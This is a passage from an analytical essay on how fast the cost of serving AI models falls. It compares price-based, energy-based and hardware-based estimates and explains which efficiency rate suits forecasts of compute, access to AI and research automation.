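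Prices also depend on how fast a model is served. A reader of the LessWrong analysis questioned its assumption that the lowest price of an open model is close to the cost of serving it. Gundlach and colleagues agreed that many providers probably still tune their service for low latency, but hoped that using the cheapest provider of each model would reduce the problem, or at least select providers that make similar choices. In Erdil's simplified model, the prices in a series could fall up to threefold with no new software if the cheapest provider moved from the fast end of the serving frontier to the slow end.

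### Following one open model over time

The best price test would follow a single open model. An analyst would record each month's price from every provider that serves the model at a stated precision and within a narrow band of speeds, then divide out the falling cost of chips. Model size would stay constant and competition would keep markups low, but utilisation would still be unknown.

No published series appears to do all of this. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) comes closest. It uses archived web pages to recover 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. One of its indices, which compares each listing only with its own price a month earlier, fell by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. That index covers both proprietary and open models, and it doesn't match speed or precision.

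A fall of 7% is too small to reflect the fall in serving costs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, which alone would cut the cost of a token by about a third each year. Taken literally, the two figures imply that serving software got 28% worse each year (1.07 / 1.49 = 0.72), but tests that keep the chip the same show it improving.

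The more likely explanation is that providers leave list prices unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a company changing the price of an existing proprietary model. The lowest price for an old model can even rise when a cheap provider stops serving it. Zhu found that same-model prices rose by about 27% a year for 56 models with usage data in 2025. List prices also don't include discounts for large customers and for cached input.

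Zhu has released the data, so someone could add speed and precision to the listings for popular open models. Even then, the series might reflect when providers revise their price lists more than when their software improves.

### From 5–10× a year to 3× a year

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues get around sticky prices by comparing different models that reach the same test score. Their method has five steps:

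1. They collect archived prices from Artificial Analysis for April 2024 to November 2025, keeping the lowest input and output price for each model.
2. They multiply these by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's test runs, which gives the cost of running the whole test.
3. They drop any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost.
4. They fit a regression of cost on score and date.
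5. They repeat the fit with open-weight models only, then divide by the fall in hardware prices.

The regression is:

log(cost of test) = constant + *b* × log(score / (1 − score)) + *g* × date

The score is written in this form because it must stay between 0% and 100%. The slope *g* gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. The table shows this change as the factor by which cost falls each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

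| Models in the fit | GPQA-Diamond (science) | AIME (maths) | SWE-bench Verified (software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models, all licences | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× (0.7–32) |
| Best models, open only | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) | Too few |
| Best models, open only, net of hardware | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) | Too few |
| Every open model, net of hardware | 0.85× (0.4–1.7) | 1.9× (1.0–3.6) | Too few |

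The widely used figure of 3× a year comes from the third row. The hardware step divides by 1/0.7, or 1.43, on the assumption that the cost of a given level of chip performance falls 30% a year. Using Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49 would give 3.1× on both tests.

Dividing by general chip performance may be wrong, though, because newer chips can gain more in inference than in peak arithmetic. If inference capacity per dollar grew faster than the general figure, some of the 3× comes from hardware. Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell chips, so a smooth yearly rate fits a 19-month period only loosely.

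Restricting the regression to open models, which is meant to remove the effect of changing profit margins, barely changes the GPQA-Diamond result but cuts the AIME result by more than half. Shrinking margins can't easily explain that difference, because the prices for both tests come from the same list. Leaving out proprietary models must also change which models the regression compares.

Restricting the data to the best models matters even more. When every open model is included, the hardware-adjusted cost of a given GPQA-Diamond score shows no clear fall. Gundlach and colleagues reply that buyers will usually pick the cheapest model that is good enough, and that developers of other models may have had other goals, such as low latency. That is a fair defence for estimating what a careful buyer pays, but a forecast of the world's output also depends on which models people actually run.

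### Why 3× a year is not a serving multiplier

The paper's results suggest that better and smaller models, rather than better serving, account for much of the 3×. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models by GPQA-Diamond score, the cost of reaching the highest scores fell 31× a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7×. Faster serving software should help strong and weak models by broadly similar factors, so it can't explain that gap, but progress in reaching high scores with smaller models can. The cost of a test also depends on how much a model writes, so a model that reaches the same score with half the tokens halves the cost, even if chips produce tokens no faster.

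The earlier LessWrong analysis gives another reason to attribute the improvement to the models themselves. It compared prices from a single period for models with different release dates, so providers were serving both old and new models on current chips and, presumably, current software. Software improvements that speed up all models equally lower all these prices equally, so they don't affect the comparison. The price differences therefore mostly reflect the models' design, plus any serving features that only the newer models support.

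Even so, the analysis found that prices fell 7–28× a year, or about 12× on average, among the cheapest open models in three bands of scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A regression that included all models in a range of scores gave 3–4× a year. Gundlach and colleagues summarised the results as 3–10× a year. If a method that leaves out most serving progress finds a rate at least as high as one that includes it, then model improvements probably account for most of the decline in both. The tests and periods differ, so this is suggestive at best.

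They also split the price into the number of active parameters needed for a given score and the price per parameter. Price per parameter is much closer to a measure of serving efficiency, and they found a relatively small trend in it among high-quality models.

The combined software gain of 3× a year can still serve as a loose ceiling on improvement in serving software, provided markups and utilisation stay steady and models don't become less efficient. If the serving multiplier grows 1.6× a year, that leaves 3 / 1.6, or about 1.9×, for better models, which is plausible. The 2.45× a year fitted to the GB300's server results would leave only 1.2×, which looks too low and is another reason to doubt that rate as a general trend. But the intervals run from about 1.4× to 8×, so this check can reject only extreme fits.

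### Why price estimates disagree

Published estimates of the yearly fall in price range from 1.07× to 900×.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Which prices count | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier | Test score | Lowest price per token | About three years | 9–900× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Test score | Lowest cost, including tokens used | Since 2023 | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all licences | Test score | Best models' cost, including tokens used | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5–12× |
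| Du, economy models | Price tier | Selected list prices | 2020–2026 | 1.9× |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted | Estimated capability | All listed prices per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7× |
| Zhu, same model | The model | All listed prices per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07× |

Epoch AI's earlier estimate varied widely because the price of matching a strong model fell much faster than the price of matching a weak one. The estimate also covered only the price per token. Newer reasoning models generate far more tokens per answer, so the cost per answer can rise even when the price per token falls.

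Epoch AI's newer estimate, from September 2026, corrects for that. According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, Epoch AI used five tests of maths, science and games of skill, and found that the cost of a given result falls 47% every quarter, which compounds to about 13× a year. Zhu notes that the estimate uses the cheapest way to reach each score across models, reasoning settings and token limits. Epoch AI acknowledges that companies may tune their models for particular tests, in which case the cost of real work has fallen by less.

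The 13× includes the effects of cheaper chips and thinner margins, so it is fairest to compare it with the 5–12× that Gundlach and colleagues find before restricting the data to open models and adjusting for hardware. The remaining gap is modest. Epoch AI's data begin in 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues suspect that prices fell unusually fast in the market's first years.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) groups models by price and market position instead of by performance. Prices halve every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, falling by about 1.9× and 1.6× a year respectively. Flagship prices follow no clear exponential trend. Grouping by price hides much of the decline, because a new model that offers last year's flagship performance for $0.40 per million tokens joins the economy tier. The tiers also seem inconsistent, since Du's example of a middle-tier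 decline starts with GPT-4 at $30, above that tier's stated limit of $5.

Du also finds a break in the price trend in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o at a much lower price than GPT-4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14 per million tokens. Du interprets this as the point when competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices. The explanation is plausible, but the statistical evidence is weak. Du had only 16 prices from before the break and 44 from after it, and searched for the date with the strongest result, so the reported *p*-value of 0.005 makes the result look stronger than it is.

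If Du is right about competition, a price trend fitted across May 2024 would mix two different processes. Gundlach and colleagues' data start only a month earlier, so their estimate comes almost entirely from the more competitive period. Du's cost breakdown doesn't separate the two processes either. Du attributes essentially the whole decline to software and model design, but calculates that share as what other factors leave unexplained, so it could include the effect of thinner margins.

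Zhu's quality-adjusted index falls more slowly than the estimates based on test scores because it averages over all the benchmarked models on sale, including many that a careful buyer would avoid. The 95% interval for its rate of decline is 1.1–2.4× a year. The average list price of these models rose slightly, so the whole decline comes from newer models being more capable. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the index didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026.

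The weighting can change such an index as much as the method does. For the 56 models with usage data, a version of Zhu's index fell about 7× in 2025 when every listing counted equally, and about 22× when Zhu weighted models by token usage. Buyers evidently moved towards models that offered more for the money.

A cost per completed task would be more useful than a price per token, but Zhu has withdrawn an earlier result on it. In the November 2026 version, estimates of the yearly change in this cost range from a 2.2-fold rise to a 1.6-fold fall, depending on which months the index covers, and every interval is consistent with no change. Zhu had token counts from only one point in summer 2026 and had to apply them to all earlier months.

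### Energy as a second check

A busy chip draws fairly steady power, so when its throughput rises, the energy per token falls. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) served requests on eight H100s one at a time instead of in full batches. Throughput fell 11-fold but power fell only 1.5-fold, so each token took 6.6 times as much energy. Energy use is an independent check only if someone has measured it. SemiAnalysis assumes fixed power per chip in its per-megawatt figures, so they repeat the throughput results in different units.

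Yang and Armour measured 86 open-weight models on seven tests and divided each model's energy use by its average score. They looked for a trend by release date on three systems: a consumer graphics card, a workstation card and a server with eight H100s. The estimated energy per score point rose by factors of 1.18, 1.77 and 1.07 a year, respectively, but all three 95% intervals include no change.

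This seems to contradict *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), which found a 3.1× efficiency gain between 2023 and 2025 after controlling for hardware, but the two studies held different things fixed.

| | Saad-Falcon and colleagues | Yang and Armour |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mostly local devices, with hardware gains separated out | The same chip for all models in each trend |
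| Load | Mainly one request at a time | Full batches |
| Tasks | Real user queries | Seven tests, with long reasoning included |
| Models | 2023–2025 | July 2024 to August 2026, few from before mid-2025 |
| Result | 3.1× over the whole period | No detectable trend |

The load probably explains part of the difference. With one request at a time, a newer mixture-of-experts model can use much less energy than an older model that uses all its parameters. In full batches, where users share each read of the weights, the saving is smaller. Switching on reasoning also raised energy use about 3.7-fold in Yang and Armour's tests, often for a small gain in score.

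Typical and record results differ for energy use, as they do for prices. The most efficient model on each system used 5 to 32 times less energy per score point than the oldest models tested, although the average showed no trend. Part of that improvement may come simply from testing more models, as with benchmark records.

Gundlach and colleagues describe their estimate of 3× a year as similar to Saad-Falcon and colleagues' 3.1×, but the 3.1× covers the whole period from 2023 to 2025. Over those two years, it works out to about 1.8× a year, whereas 3× a year would compound to 9×. The energy result therefore supports the 3× estimate much less than the similar figures suggest.

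Neither trend can confirm or refute a fitted serving multiplier, because both compare different models. Yang and Armour ran everything on one version of vLLM, so their trend excludes improvements in serving software. Their test of number formats is more relevant, since it keeps the model and chip fixed. Across 28 pairs, moving from 16-bit to 8-bit weights cut energy use by 27% with almost no change in scores, so the same energy produces about 1.4 times as much output. That fits the earlier finding that halving the bits gives much less than twice the speed.

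The researchers could provide the missing check by repeating the measurements on the same models and chips with vLLM releases from different years. They would need to meter the same components each time, because the choice of components can change the result. Yang and Armour found that a GB10, a small desktop system, used 0.61 times as much energy as the workstation card when they counted only the GPU, but 1.03 times as much when they counted the whole chip package.

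## Projecting effective inference compute

A forecaster projects effective inference compute by multiplying the growth of chip capacity by the growth of the serving multiplier. The result is correct only if neither factor includes the other's gains, and estimates of chip growth differ in what they include.

### How fast chip capacity is growing

In its May 2026 newsletter essay, Epoch AI projects that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size, with prompts of fixed length, will grow 3.4× a year. The total arithmetic speed of the world's chips grows 3.4× a year and their total memory bandwidth 4.1×, and the slower trend limits growth in the long run. Growth could be closer to 4.1× while bandwidth is the bottleneck, especially for long prompts, but the difference was minimal when Epoch AI modelled requests with 8,000 and 128,000 input tokens. The essay is one of Epoch AI's more informal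 pieces, which represent only their writers' views.

A later estimate from the same institute is higher. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) estimates that capacity for agentic work grew 4.6×, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6×. According to iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the 90% interval for the agentic figure is 4.2–5.1×. That interval covers uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies sold, but not about how well the index measures real throughput.

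| | May 2026 projection | November 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 3.4× a year | 4.6× in one year |
| Period | Trend extended to 2032 | Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 |
| Chips modelled | GB200 and GB300 racks, about 40% of the world's AI compute | All AI chips sold so far |
| Each request | 8,000 to 128,000 new input tokens, 1,000 output tokens | 262,000 tokens already in the cache, about 1,000 new ones |

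The November estimate covers an unusual year, in which buyers moved from Nvidia's Hopper chips to Blackwell. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips provided about 73% of capacity for agentic work but only 50% of peak compute. Agentic work widens this gap because its long cached contexts benefit from Blackwell's larger memory.

Epoch AI expects slower growth from here. On its index, the next chip upgrade should bring only 2.2× per chip, against 8× for the last one. Sales data also suggest a slowdown. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, and total capacity can't keep growing faster than the yearly additions to it. If no chips retire:

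next year's growth = 1 + (share of capacity added in the past year × growth in additions)

After a year of 4.6× growth, 78% of capacity (1 − 1/4.6) was added within that year. If additions keep growing 3.3× a year, total capacity grows 3.6× in the next year (1 + 0.78 × 3.3), then 3.4× and 3.3× in the two years after that. Over the three years, capacity grows about 40×, almost the same as it would at the May rate (3.4³ = 39×).

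Additions may grow more slowly than that. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. If additions grow 2.5× a year, the same formula gives only 20× over three years. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

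### Counting 4-bit serving once

Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives about 1.8, the extra growth that comes from memory, links between chips and low-precision arithmetic. The index already includes 4-bit arithmetic, so multiplying it by the full gain from 4-bit serving counts part of that gain twice.

The Kimi K2.6 example shows roughly how large the 4-bit gain is. At ordinary speeds, arithmetic limits the rack's throughput, and each request takes about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. Multiplying by the 4-bit weights takes roughly 0.8 milliseconds of that. At 8 bits the chips work at half the speed, so that part would take 1.6 milliseconds and the whole request 2.3. Calculating in 4 bits therefore raises throughput by about 1.5×.

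The next table follows a hypothetical fleet that starts with only old chips and then adds new ones. The numbers reproduce the 2.6× and 4.6× totals, but the split between memory and 4-bit support is an assumption.

| Capacity (starting fleet = 100) | Old chips | New chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting 8-bit compute only | 100 | 160 | 260 |
| Adding better memory and links | 100 | 240 | 340 |
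| Adding 4-bit serving on new chips | 100 | 360 | 460 |
| Adding 4-bit weight storage on old chips | 130 | 360 | 490 |

Multiplying the index's 4.6× by the 1.5× gain, for a total of 6.9×, double-counts 4-bit serving on the new chips, which the 460 already includes. The only gain left to add is on old chips, which can store 4-bit weights but can't calculate with them. The total is 4.9× if the index is based on 8-bit weights on those chips, or 4.6× if it is already based on 4-bit storage everywhere.

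Wide expert parallelism raises the same problem because it depends on fast links that the index already counts as part of the chip's performance. The May projection needs a different correction because its starting level assumes 4-bit weights, chunked prefill and speculative decoding. A forecaster who starts from that level should count only improvements beyond those three.

### The software that the installed fleet runs

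Because the world's output depends on what every provider runs, the multiplier for the whole fleet is an average, weighted by each group's capacity with base-year software:

fleet multiplier = sum of (share of base-year capacity × multiplier for that share)

If half the capacity runs software that has improved 1.6× and the other half still runs base-year software, the fleet multiplier is 1.3.

A steady delay in adopting better software lowers the level of output without changing its growth rate. Suppose the best software improves 1.6× a year and the average provider runs six months behind. The fleet then produces 1/√1.6, or 79%, of what it could. If the best software stopped improving, the fleet would still gain 1.26× as providers caught up. A forecaster who sets the starting level from benchmarks of the best software and then applies a growth rate will therefore overstate each year's output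 by the same 26%.

Fast growth in chips also changes which gains matter. If capacity grows 3.4× a year, about 71% of it is always less than a year old. After three years, today's chips would provide only 2.5% of the total, even if none were retired. An efficiency gain made on the GB300 this year will therefore matter little by then unless it carries over to chips not yet released. Gains from software maturing on a particular chip don't carry over. However, a hardware projection based on specifications doesn't account for the untuned software that each new generation starts with.

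### Three scenarios to the end of 2028

The projection starts from Epoch AI's figure of 20 billion output tokens per second for the GB200 and GB300 chips in place at the end of 2025, serving Kimi K2.6 with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request. All three scenarios use the same hardware growth of 3.4× a year, which compounds to 11.6× after two years and 39.3× after three. They differ only in the serving multiplier.

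- **Gains stop.** The multiplier stays at 1.
- **Gains level off.** The multiplier approaches 1.54 (1/0.65), the most that perfect software could add by Epoch AI's calibration. Progress starts at 1.6× a year and slows as the ceiling gets closer.
- **The fitted rate continues.** The multiplier grows 1.6× a year, the average of the three same-chip series.

For the second scenario, the levelling curve from the section on fitting becomes:

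log multiplier = log(1.54) × (1 − *e*^(−1.09 × years))

| Scenario | Multiplier after 1, 2 and 3 years | Effective compute at the end of 2028 | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains stop | 1, 1, 1 | 39.3 × 1 = 39× | 0.8 trillion |
| Gains level off | 1.33, 1.47, 1.51 | 39.3 × 1.51 = 59× | 1.2 trillion |
| Fitted rate continues | 1.6, 2.56, 4.1 | 39.3 × 4.1 = 161× | 3.2 trillion |

The last column assumes that every chip serves users full-time and none trains models, so it describes capacity, not expected output. It also leaves out the chips that made up the other 60% of the world's compute in 2025.

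Most of the spread in the total comes from whether the fitted rate continues. The total is 1.5× higher with a ceiling than with no progress, and 2.7× higher with constant growth than with the ceiling. Leaving out one of the three series also moves the average rate to 1.3× or 1.9× a year, which changes the result of the third scenario to 86× or 270×.

Constant growth looks hard to sustain for this workload. At 1.6× a year, the multiplier would pass the 1.54 ceiling after about 11 months. Better drafting wouldn't help much beyond that point, because arithmetic limits the rack. Formats below 4 bits would help only if chips could calculate in them and the model stayed accurate. The levelling scenario therefore seems more realistic for short, new prompts. For coding agents, by contrast, software that reuses caches was still producing large gains in 2026, but a projection for agents would need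 its own starting level, hardware path and ceiling.

The hardware path is also uncertain. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that installed compute has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, which fits the path assumed here. But 8-bit compute grew only 2.6× over the latest year, which doesn't fit, and short prompts are limited mainly by arithmetic. At 2.6× a year, capacity would grow 17.6× over three years and every total in the table would fall by 55%. That error is large but smaller than the fourfold gap between the highest and lowest scenarios.

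Forecasts of chip numbers offer a rough check. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) cites Epoch AI figures of about 20 million AI chips in August 2026 and 200 million by the end of 2028. A tenfold rise in 28 months is 2.7× a year. For compute to grow 3.4× a year, the average chip would also have to improve by about 1.3× a year, which is plausible. But if the count already converts newer chips into older equivalents, compute would grow only 2.7× a year.

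Money may be the tighter limit. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft made $230 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. If chip performance per dollar rises 49% a year, that growth in spending buys about 3.2 times as much new capacity, close to the assumed path. But to stay on the path, the five companies would need to spend about $525 billion a quarter by late 2027, an annual rate of $2.1 trillion. Analysts expect well over $1 trillion for 2027 as a whole. The path could still hold if inference per dollar improves faster than general performance per dollar, as it did with Blackwell, but 3.4× is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

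Capacity may not keep up with demand even in the fastest scenario, where it grows 5.4× a year. Epoch AI finds that the number of tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, has grown about 10× a year. Those counts include input tokens and mix large models with small ones, so they can't be compared directly with the capacity in the table. If the gap is real, providers will probably raise prices for large models and move everyday users to smaller ones.

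### Which rate a forecast needs

Forecasters also use inference efficiency to predict who will have access to strong AI, or how fast AI could automate research. Many of these forecasts need the fixed-capability gain instead of the serving multiplier. The choice depends on whether the forecast lets the model change. The serving multiplier applies to forecasts of how many tokens of one model the world can produce. A forecast of how much work of a given quality the world can produce needs the fixed-capability gain, because a smaller model can take over the job.

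The projection can change a lot depending on whether we hold the model or its capability fixed. Suppose the world's chips could run a million copies of a model that does the work of a junior programmer. If chip capacity grows 3.4× a year and serving software improves 1.6×, they could run 5.4 million copies of the same model a year later. If we replace the 1.6× software gain with the fixed-capability gain of 3× a year, the adjusted estimate from falling prices, they could run 10.2 million model instances of the same skill, many of them newer and smaller models.

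*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that people with small budgets will eventually get nearly the same performance as the richest companies. Part of the argument concerns the size of model that a user can run on a budget of one cent per million tokens, which grows as hardware (*g_h*) and inference algorithms (*g_inf*) improve. The paper calls the extent of algorithmic progress in inference an open question, and estimates it from the falling price of a given level of performance. It uses the slowest published decline, 9× a year, partly to limit the effect of competition on the estimate.

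A fixed-capability gain is the right rate to use here, because the user cares about performance and not about any particular model. The 9× includes gains from speculative decoding, distillation, better training and cheaper chips, so hardware growth and *g_inf* must multiply to 9. With the paper's hardware growth of 1.4× a year, *g_inf* is 9 / 1.4 = 6.4×. Using 9× as *g_inf* and then multiplying by 1.4 would count hardware twice.

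The calculation squares this rate, so errors in it grow quickly. The rate is squared because developers train larger models on more data, so a model ten times as large corresponds to 100 times as much training compute.

| Assumed growth in affordable model size | Growth in equivalent training compute |
|---|---|
| 9× a year (the paper's rate) | 81× a year |
| 3 × 1.4 = 4.2× a year (price trend net of hardware) | 18× a year |
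| 1.6 × 1.4 = 2.2× a year (serving multiplier only) | 5× a year |

The paper then multiplies by a factor of 2.8× a year for better training algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that this factor overlaps with the price trend, but they expect the overlap to be small because better training mostly makes better use of data. With the serving multiplier alone, the user would still catch up, but much later.

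Models of an intelligence explosion require more care in choosing a multiplier. Tadepalli notes that earlier ones, including one from the AI Futures Project, measure research in a single unit, so enough copies of a weak AI can replace any stronger one. Doubling the number of copies then has the same effect as doubling the AI's productivity, which makes it easy to enter a fixed-capability gain where a serving multiplier belongs. If the forecast follows the newest AI each year, that AI's extra skill may already be counted elsewhere in the calculation, and the number of copies should depend on its size and on serving software. A fixed-capability gain is correct if the forecast counts workers at a fixed level of skill.

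Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the output per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. The efficiency term should use the gain at fixed capability, excluding hardware improvements. That gain should be multiplied by a serving multiplier if it was measured by counting arithmetic operations, which leaves out most serving gains, but not if it was inferred from prices, which already reflect them.

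The choice of rate matters because the model's result is close to the threshold. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort yields 1.07 doublings of efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress can keep accelerating on fixed chips only if this figure exceeds 1 and a similar condition holds for capability. An explosion occurs in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

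The estimated return is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain. If a forecaster replaced a fixed-capability gain of 3× a year with a serving gain of 1.6×, the estimated return would fall from 1.07 to about 0.46. That is well below the threshold, so using the wrong kind of rate could reverse the conclusion.

Estimates of how many AI agents the world could run depend on the same choice. *The Epoch Brief* for October 2026 gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents in the near future, assuming they run on cheap models. That assumption limits how capable the agents are. A serving multiplier could raise the number of agents of each type, but it wouldn't make them more capable.

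### Faster serving in reinforcement learning

Serving software also affects training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a checker or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so a faster serving engine lets a developer collect more of them from the same chips in the same time.

The benefit depends on how much of the process consists of generation. If generation takes 70% of the time (an invented share) and becomes 1.6 times as fast, the earlier formula for partial speed-ups gives:

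overall speed-up = 1 / (0.3 + 0.7/1.6) = 1.36×

Even infinitely fast generation would give only 3.3×, because scoring and updating the model would still take 30% of the original time.

Some serving techniques are better suited than others to generating attempts for training. Speculative decoding with rejection sampling keeps the model's probabilities unchanged, so it doesn't alter the data. But the main model changes as it trains, and unless developers also update the drafting model, it will guess the main model's tokens less and less accurately. Quantisation alters the probabilities, so the attempts come from a slightly different model than the one being trained. Developers have to correct for the difference or accept some error.

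Public benchmarks have only begun to cover this kind of training. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that the latest round added a reinforcement learning test using the open model Qwen3.5-397B. It also reports software gains on unchanged hardware of about 20% for AMD and 20–85% for NVIDIA, depending on the model and task. Those gains are for training in general, so they don't show how much faster generation has become.

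Faster serving delivers a model's answers sooner or at lower cost, but it doesn't make the model more capable per token. A developer can use the savings to run more reinforcement learning, which produces a new model with different weights. Any improvement then counts as a model gain, even though better serving software helped make it possible. A forecaster would count that improvement twice by adding a bonus for reinforcement learning to the serving multiplier while also using a fixed-capability gain fitted to the resulting models.
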